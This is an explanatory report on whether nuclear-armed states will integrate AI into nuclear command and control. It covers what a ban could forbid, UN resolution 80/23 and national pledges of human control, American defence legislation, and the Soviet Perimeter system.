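# Will nuclear-armed states or rogue actors put AI into nuclear systems despite international bans?

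## What counts as AI in a nuclear system, and what would a ban forbid?

Eight states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea. A ninth, Israel, almost certainly has them but has never confirmed it. Each needs to be able to detect an attack, decide how to respond and get orders to the people who fire the weapons. The people, sensors, computers and communication links that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s. Machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and image recognition, came much later, and governments and campaigners have argued in the past few years about whether to keep it out of nuclear decisions.

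Almost everyone in the debate agrees that a machine should not order a nuclear strike. They agree far less about software that supports the decision, which might filter radar tracks, search satellite pictures for missile launchers or suggest responses to a president. A state could obey a ban on machines ordering strikes and still automate much of this supporting work.

### From sensor to launch crew

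The United States publishes more about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than the other eight nuclear-armed states do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate American NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

The first sign of an attack would be a missile's heat, which infrared satellites detect within minutes of liftoff, before ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland track the missile through the middle of its flight, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes. Software already does much of the detecting and tracking, while human operators interpret what it reports, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026).

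The readings then go to warning centres, which judge whether an attack is under way. American centres normally draw on two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so that one faulty instrument cannot by itself cause a false warning of an attack. Software merges the data at this step.

If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers. The president alone holds launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may advise against an order but must pass it on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control. Software at this stage provides decision support, which means it sorts information or suggests options to the people who decide, often from war plans that staff had prepared long before.

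The launch order travels as an emergency action message to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and command aircraft can relay it if the ground centres are destroyed. Computers carry the message and help crews check that it is genuine. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no known system lets a leader ignite a missile's engines by pressing a button. The order goes down a chain of people, whose job includes preventing unauthorised launches.

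How long all this may take depends on a state's plans. Under launch on warning, which American officials tend to call "launch under attack", a state fires after its sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons explode. This can leave a leader minutes to decide. A state can wait if it trusts its second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after it has been hit. That trust usually rests on submarines at sea, which are hard for an attacker to find.

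### Where AI could go

Lin places the possible uses of AI between two extremes. The harmless extreme is a word processor that completes a staff officer's phrase, which is AI inside nuclear command but which nobody objects to. The other is a machine that orders a launch, which Lin calls absurd on its face and says nobody has seriously proposed. The claim that nobody has proposed it is slightly overstated, since *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites two American writers who want a US version of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating after the leadership is dead.

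Maintenance is among the least harmful uses of AI in a nuclear system. A model predicts which part of a missile will fail, and a wrong prediction usually wastes a spare part or causes a delay. Few people object to using AI for the cyber defence of NC3 networks either, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions this as an area where American work continues.

Early warning is harder to classify. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Similar software could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or detect a failing sensor. These uses could prevent a false alarm, but they also mean that an algorithm discards some evidence before any person looks at the rest.

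AI could also help with intelligence analysis, such as searching satellite images for launch preparations, and with war planning, such as working out the best route for a cruise missile. In a crisis, decision support could extend to ranking responses. Guidance of delivery vehicles is separate because it begins after the launch order. Computers have steered missiles for decades, but newer techniques could let a nuclear-armed drone find its own way to a target unsupervised.

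These labels are only a rough guide to danger. Lin suggests asking whether mistakes would do little harm, whether companies already do something similar, whether people have time to review the output, and whether there is a right answer to check it against. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system still works with the AI switched off, and if something independent of the AI can catch a failure. The same software could be more dangerous when used to choose targets in the middle of a war than in peacetime, because war leaves no time for review.

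### Rules and machine learning

A ban on AI would also have to define which software it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) lists Cold War examples: the logistics of launch orders, missile targeting and guidance, and some early warning. Read literally, a ban on AI could cover equipment that has been in service for half a century.

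That older software was rule-based, meaning programmers wrote down in advance what the computer should do with each kind of input. For example, a rule might tell it to raise an alarm if an object of a certain speed rises from a certain region. In machine learning, engineers give the system examples instead of writing rules, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Large language models like ChatGPT use deep learning, a kind of machine learning that stacks many layers of calculations.

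The difference matters most for testing. An engineer can in principle follow a rule-based program from input to output and find the instruction that caused a false alarm. A large trained network may have billions of parameters, and in general nobody can work out from them what rule the network follows. Testers instead run cases with known answers and count the errors. The resulting error rate is reliable only for cases that resemble the ones they ran.

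Missile tests and space launches are common enough to teach a model what a launch looks like, but there is no comparable record of nuclear crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as a common worry. Developers can therefore test fairly well whether a model detects launches, but not whether it can tell if a launch is an attack. Agahi makes a similar distinction, because recognizing an attack requires political and military context that the software may lack.

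Rule-based software copes badly with situations its programmers did not foresee, and Su and colleagues recall that in 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system falsely indicated incoming American missiles. Deep learning systems can also fail in a less predictable way, by reporting with full confidence an object that is not there. Safety reviews have usually assumed that nuclear systems behave largely as designed and that tests can confirm this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that neither assumption may still hold.

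### Four things a ban could mean

People who call for a ban on AI in nuclear weapons may have any of four rules in mind, and these differ a good deal in how they would affect particular uses. The narrowest forbids giving AI the authority to launch. A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to take part in a decision before a machine can carry it out. A "meaningful human control" rule is stricter because the person must also have the time, information and freedom to decide otherwise. The broadest rule would keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether.

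| Use of AI | No AI launch authority | Human in the loop | Meaningful human control | No AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which missile parts will fail | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if maintenance counts as NC3 |
| Filtering false missile tracks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people can check the result | Forbidden |
| Recommending a response to a leader | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only with time and other evidence | Forbidden |
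| Firing when a condition set in advance comes true | Disputed | Forbidden if a person must act at the time | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Deciding by itself to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Helping conventional forces find submarines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The disputed entry is a loophole because a leader who tells a machine in peacetime to fire if the capital is destroyed could claim that a human gave the order. This is a fail-deadly system, which ensures retaliation even if the leadership is dead or cut off. The Soviet Dead Hand, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, left the final decision to a person. If contact with the leadership failed during an attack, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. It would therefore arguably satisfy both of the weaker rules, even though a machine chose who made the decision.

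It is also unclear where the loop begins in "human in the loop". The American formula covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and "informing" could include monitoring radar. A 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents concerned only the decision to use the weapons. Lin finds it unclear whether such commitments cover assessing early warning data or recommending targets, and Su and colleagues find that states have not said which actions must remain under human control.

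Meaningful human control fits the worry better but is harder to define. The closest thing to a full definition comes from talks on autonomous conventional weapons, where states wanted operators to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to exercise judgment and interrupt or switch off the system, according to a UN summary that Su and colleagues cite. Russia has rejected the idea of "meaningful" control in those talks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to agree on a definition, because otherwise both could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports.

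A complete ban on AI in NC3 may be the least practical option, though it sounds the clearest. The Pentagon counts maintenance support for nuclear forces as an NC3 function, so a ban could forbid harmless uses along with dangerous ones. China uses the term "NC3" mainly for the software of its command systems, so the same treaty wording would cover different things in the two countries.

### A human in the loop with nothing to go on

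Lin gives an example in which keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. With no people involved, AI processes the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader then decides, so political control is formally intact. But the leader has only the information the system provided, and so cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

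Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, makes this worse. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects it to be strongest under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. A leader with five minutes to decide may be legally free to reject an output presented with high confidence but unable to do so in practice. Saltini notes that people can also trust a sound output too little.

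"High confidence" can also mislead when real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software catches practically every real attack and misreads only one harmless event in 100,000. If the sensors register 1,000 harmless events a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, the software gives a false alarm about once a century and a true one about once a millennium. Any given alarm is then roughly ten times as likely to be false as true. In a severe crisis an attack is more likely and an alarm deserves more weight, but recognizing the crisis takes information from outside the sensors.

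An incident in November 1979 illustrates the same point. A training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and set off a false alarm. A realistic tape contains exactly what the sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have called it real. Having two kinds of sensor doesn't protect against false data that enters after both of them, so somebody has to be able to check other sources.

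Presidents already depend on assessments that officers make from data no president will ever inspect, so relying on software differs only in degree. Still, an officer can answer questions, admit doubt and telephone a radar station. To allow similar checking and meet the stricter standard, Lin's chain would have to give the leader a second assessment that does not come from the same software, and enough time to hear it. Launch on warning may not leave that time, whatever the software does. Lin observes that a state without vulnerable silo missiles would have less need to fire on a warning, which would lower the risk from a false warning.

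### What a ban on AI in NC3 would miss

Plenty of software outside NC3 can influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries most about ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they believe. A case from spring 2026 suggests how this could happen. An AI-assisted American intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it, according to the Pentagon's account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* (2026). An outside expert in the same article says that an analyst apparently used a chatbot. It is not clear from that account whether automation bias was to blame, but none of the four rules would obviously have applied.

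The larger gap is counterforce, meaning attacks intended to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. AI could help with these attacks by finding submarines or mobile missile launchers that used to be safe. A state that doubts it could retaliate after such an attack has more reason to fire early. A rival could create that doubt using only conventional forces, without putting any AI in its own NC3.

Rogue actors also fit the four rules awkwardly. The term covers states that openly reject the common rules, as well as groups or individuals acting without a government's authority. A rogue state with nuclear weapons has an NC3 system, and other governments can at least demand that it keep AI out. A group without nuclear weapons has no such system, so it would have to interfere with someone else's. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts have already discussed cyber operations by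 third parties who want to provoke a conflict.

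## Which limits exist, and which nuclear-armed states accept them?

No treaty in force forbids states from putting AI into their nuclear systems, or even from giving a machine launch authority. The existing limits are a UN resolution that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for, an appeal from countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and some public promises. The United States, Britain, France, China and India have said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not known to have said this. None of the nine has promised to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether.

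Binding agreements on nuclear weapons themselves have meanwhile become scarcer. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and left those forces without any formal limit, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2026 the conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026). The NPT dates from 1968 and recognises only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states.

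Neither treaty had a clause on AI, so the end of New START removed no AI limit. The failed review may matter more for AI, because reviews are among the few occasions on which those five governments have to discuss their nuclear policies with everyone else. At the previous review, in 2022, the United States, Britain and France presented a joint promise about human control.

### The 2025 UN resolution

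Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments can choose to tell others how they carry out these policies, as far as national security allows.

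In the remaining paragraphs, which are about process, the Assembly says states should work out common understandings and confidence-building measures. These measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that lower suspicion without proving compliance. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether that session has produced a follow-up resolution.

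*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". It is also milder than a ban. The Assembly asks for human control over systems that contain AI, which assumes that some will. A state could use machine learning throughout its early warning network and still claim to comply, as long as people controlled and oversaw the network in some sense.

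The resolution leaves that sense open. Iran voted in favour and praised the text for underlining "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in it. It is also somewhat unclear which states should publish policies. In UN documents "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that this request, unlike the demand for human control, is not addressed to them.

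Mexico had softened the draft during several months of consultations, and told the other delegations that it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing. Switzerland thought the changes had broadened support. Egypt regretted them, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), because the text had lost much of its ambition and the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

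### Who voted against it

Six nuclear-armed states voted no: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports an almost identical result in an earlier vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, with 115 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions.

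A vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government wants to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that records UN votes, lists separate votes on two paragraphs. One, on technical flaws in AI such as malfunctions and hallucinations, passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the 2026 agenda, and eight states voted against it. States did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so the count does not show which of them would reject that demand by itself.

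In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France objected on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three governments also restated their commitment to human control.

The missing benefits can hardly be the whole reason, since Australia wanted the text to mention more of AI's opportunities and still voted for it, while Japan, which wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how they should behave. This explanation seems more plausible, particularly as the three Western governments had already promised most of what the resolution asks for.

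The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. In the First Committee in 2024, the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in general, which only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a similar text a year later, arguing that it could lead to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Britain and France neither opposed that text nor abstained, so their resistance seems specific to nuclear weapons.

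The general resolution led to the first UN gathering on military AI, three days of informal talks among governments and campaigners in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### The objection about definitions

Russia gave the most detailed reasons for voting no, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so they could interpret any commitment differently. Russia also argued that AI in nuclear systems should be discussed as part of broader talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

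The point about definitions is fair, since the existing pledges leave their key terms undefined. But it is a better argument against a treaty than against a promise, because a government can announce a rule for its own forces in its own words. Russia did not do so in its statement. India raised a similar difficulty, that the concepts lack a common interpretation, but still told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons.

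India abstained for other reasons. It thinks that AI could improve NC3 in some ways and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states, according to RSIS. Pakistan complained that the text was too narrow because it left out nuclear risks from AI outside NC3. It also thought that the text overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run NC3 and what they disclose about it.

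Israel and North Korea do not appear in Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes. Both spoke about other nuclear resolutions at the same session. North Korea rejected paragraphs that called on it to give up its weapons. Neither mentioned AI, so any account of why they opposed the resolution is a guess.

### An appeal from countries without nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons entirely for the countries that join it. None of its 75 parties has nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference, the parties warned that using AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference,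 warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*.

The mention of early warning shows that the parties are worried about more than the launch order. But the declaration has very little force as a limit, because the parties are appealing to states that have not joined the treaty and have no obligations under it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Several of them have also tried to keep the treaty from binding them indirectly. A treaty normally binds only its members, but its rules can also bind other states if they become customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as an obligation. A state that objects from the start can generally escape a new customary rule. The United States, Britain and France told the First Committee in 2025 that they do not accept any argument that the treaty contributes to customary law, and Israel and Pakistan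 took the same position. India said only that the treaty does not bind it.

Supporters of the treaty reply that it works through public pressure. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, credited the conference with some influence on nuclear powers, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for victims of France's nuclear explosions. Even if she is right, governments can compensate people for past tests without changing how they plan to fight a nuclear war, so the same pressure is less likely to keep AI out of command systems.

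### What each state has promised

In October 2022, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in making a very similar commitment that year.

Donald Trump's administration restated the pledge after he returned to office in January 2025. In a joint explanation that France read out on 31 October 2025, the three governments said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that the pledge will last, because the same administration reversed the American vote on military AI in general within days of restating it.

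| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public promise about AI and nuclear use | Reaches software that informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| France | Against | Same as the United States | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
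| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None known | No promise |
| Russia | Against | None known | No promise |
| Israel | Against | None known | No promise |
| North Korea | Against | None known | No promise |

The Western promise is the broadest of these, because "informing" should cover at least some of the software that handles warning data. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

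India has become slightly more emphatic that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025 its delegate described this as India's position. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and called this a principle that India espouses, according to News India Times (2026). In the same speech India offered to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. It made no such offer about AI, even though a rule that humans decide would seem to constrain India less.

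All of these are statements of policy, and a government can change its policy without breaking any law. Detecting whether a government has quietly stopped keeping its promise is a separate problem. The pledges still have some value, because officials who want to automate a nuclear decision would have to argue against their own government's stated position, and other governments can cite that position to their government. Nobody can do that with Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which can still say they never agreed to such limits.

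A state can stay silent without having bad intentions. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain in public how it would decide to use them. North Korea and Russia are less constrained because both talk openly about their arsenals.

### Biden and Xi in 2024

China made its promise when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

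This was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything that concerned both AI and nuclear weapons. Earlier that year they had held their first formal talks on AI, which apparently did not cover nuclear decisions, and their talks on nuclear arms had stalled. China accepted a sentence about human control while resisting most other nuclear diplomacy with the United States.

One explanation is that the sentence required very little of either country, since both could still automate everything except the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was narrower than existing US policy. Biden also had only two months left in office, and the statement did not commit his successor to further talks.

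### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for their governments to communicate about AI-related incidents, and planned a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

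The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. For example, one government could use it to explain quickly to the other that an apparent attack was caused by a malfunctioning AI system. But it does not limit what either government may build. The published descriptions do not connect it to nuclear weapons, and Trump said after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

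The two presidents met again in Shenzhen, China, in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always have a part in military decisions involving "SI", the administration's term for AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

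This covers more than the 2024 statement because it applies to every major military operation, which would surely include a nuclear strike, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. But its wording is weaker. The 2024 statement's "human control over the decision" implies that a person decides, whereas a person could be "involved" in an operation by checking a message or turning a key after a machine had chosen the target and the moment.

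Bessent's individual words are weak evidence of what was agreed, because he was speaking in a television interview and diplomats may have agreed on something more precise. Trump was even vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Nothing in either account suggests that the new understanding replaces the one from 2024.

On 19 November Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, where they issued a "peace declaration". The leaders repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

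The three governments may also have discussed AI. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they were seeking an agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. Such an agreement would have been Russia's first clear pledge on the subject, but the evidence for it is thin. Pravda.Ru's article is second-hand and wrongly describes resolution 80/23 as prohibiting AI from initiating strikes. The nuclear passages that The Korea Times and ECFR quote from the declaration do not mention AI.

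The promised dialogue could still take up the subject later. Its format would suit Russia, which wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss AI among themselves. China is less certain to take part. It held arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023 but later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. It also says the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. ECFR thinks the three could start with modest steps, such as notifying one another of missile launches, but none of its suggestions involve AI. Putin acknowledged after the summit that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

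## How far has AI already entered nuclear systems?

There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state has given AI launch authority. AI has probably gone furthest in missile warning and in the cyber defence of command networks. Nearly all the evidence for this is American, and much of it describes plans and prototypes. Russia and China have displayed new weapons and built new warning sensors, but they disclose very little about the software in their command systems, and the other six nuclear-armed states disclose even less.

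The United States may look further ahead than it is, because it publishes more. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, calls the way each country's military is adopting AI "a well-kept secret."

The evidence comes in three grades. A use of AI is officially confirmed if the government or its commanders have acknowledged it. It is credibly reported if a contractor, a rival government, or named journalists or researchers have described it in some detail. It is inferred if analysts have deduced it from what a weapon would need or what a country's scientists study. Even an official confirmation may confirm only a plan to use AI.

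### American warning and command systems

In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts that later radars filtered out clutter automatically, and that by the 1970s satellites could distinguish a missile plume's heat from the background. These uses are all officially confirmed, but they are not AI in the sense that worries people now.

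The clearest official statement about newer techniques comes from Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He was mostly describing an intention, because he said that the command needed more data scientists and that there was a gap to bridge before the technology could enter "the nuclear systems architecture". He also repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop.

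His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Correll listed the two as separate items in a long programme that also includes new missiles, submarines and bombers, so his remark doesn't confirm that AI is going into the new command equipment.

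Many NC3 components still use analogue technology, and the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital equipment. This matters for AI because machine-learning models need digital data. Hays also writes that Strategic Command nominally leads the modernisation programme, but several other organisations keep much of the responsibility. AI could therefore reach one part of the network years before another.

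The record is most concrete for missile warning. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the Space Force has looked at using AI to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Together with Northrop Grumman's work on false missile tracks, these projects show that the United States is developing AI for missile warning. Neither Hays nor Agahi identifies a machine-learning system that American warning centres already rely on to judge whether an attack is under way.

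The cyber defence of nuclear networks may be further along, since Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that work on it has continued. Hays adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software agents to defend important military networks on their own. In principle, such an agent could detect a jammed or corrupted link and reroute the traffic faster than a person could. This use is uncontroversial, so governments have little reason to hide it, which may be partly why it is visible.

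There is less evidence of AI in decision support. Hays describes tools that could model how a crisis might escalate or simulate an adversary's reaction to an American move, but he presents them as possibilities. The existing tools belong to conventional forces. Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in surveillance data. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but the Air Force has not formally brought that system into nuclear operations. A wider Pentagon effort to link sensors and weapons across all the services is also meant for conventional war, though Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to NC3.

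A more worrying possibility is the use of AI for what the Pentagon calls "left of launch" action, taken against an enemy's missiles before they take off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that the kind of AI the United States used against Iran in 2026 is coming to the nuclear arsenal. It reports growing use of AI in systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what American forces could disable to prevent it. This is credibly reported, but "nuclear arsenal" is a little misleading, because finding an enemy's launchers is counterforce, which a rule about American NC3 might not cover.

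### American law on human control

In section 1638 of its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it named include checking that an order really comes from the command authorities and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. This is close to a rule that people must act before a weapon fires. But it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", so it sets a standard without banning any particular system.

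The most recent act in force, for fiscal year 2026, became law on 18 December 2025 and seems to have added little on this point. It has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The provisions that LawAI, a legal research institute, considers most important include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the nuclear provisions, covers missiles, bombers and faster warhead development in detail but does not mention AI. These summaries are selective, so they may omit a minor clause on the subject.

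The act for fiscal year 2027 might go much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. The draft would categorically ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats.

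A statute would be harder to abandon than the existing pledge, but it would be narrow. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting eight days earlier, and the committee left it out of its draft. Under the draft, software could therefore choose the targets and recommend the strike, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

Other parts of the draft cover military AI more broadly and might do more for nuclear safety in practice. They would require ways for operators to step in or shut a system down, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. A Pentagon office would do the testing, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so it's unclear whether it could test systems properly.

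None of this is law yet. The House's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon on autonomous systems. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, after elections that gave Democrats control of both from January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. These unrelated disputes could block a ban that has support in both parties.

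The Pentagon has been loosening its own rules on AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. In June Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. The administration has restated the nuclear pledge, which would be an exception to this loosening.

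### Perimeter

Russia has the best-known example of automation near the launch order, and it is about forty years old. This is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The fullest public accounts are David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) and an article that Nicholas Thompson published in *Wired* the same year. Both men interviewed Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. As they describe it, Perimeter was supposed to work like this:

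1. In peacetime the system lay mostly dormant. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on and give advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors then looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as ground tremors, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors found explosions, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff in Moscow still worked. If they did, it assumed that somebody was alive to give orders, and it left the decision to them.
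4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep, hardened bunker.
5. The crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters where a warhead would normally go.
6. The rockets flew across the country and broadcast the launch order to the nuclear forces that had survived.

Soviet planners also considered a version without the crew, in which the machine would have completed the last steps alone, but they rejected it. No government is publicly known to have come closer to giving a computer launch authority, and the technology involved was far simpler than today's.

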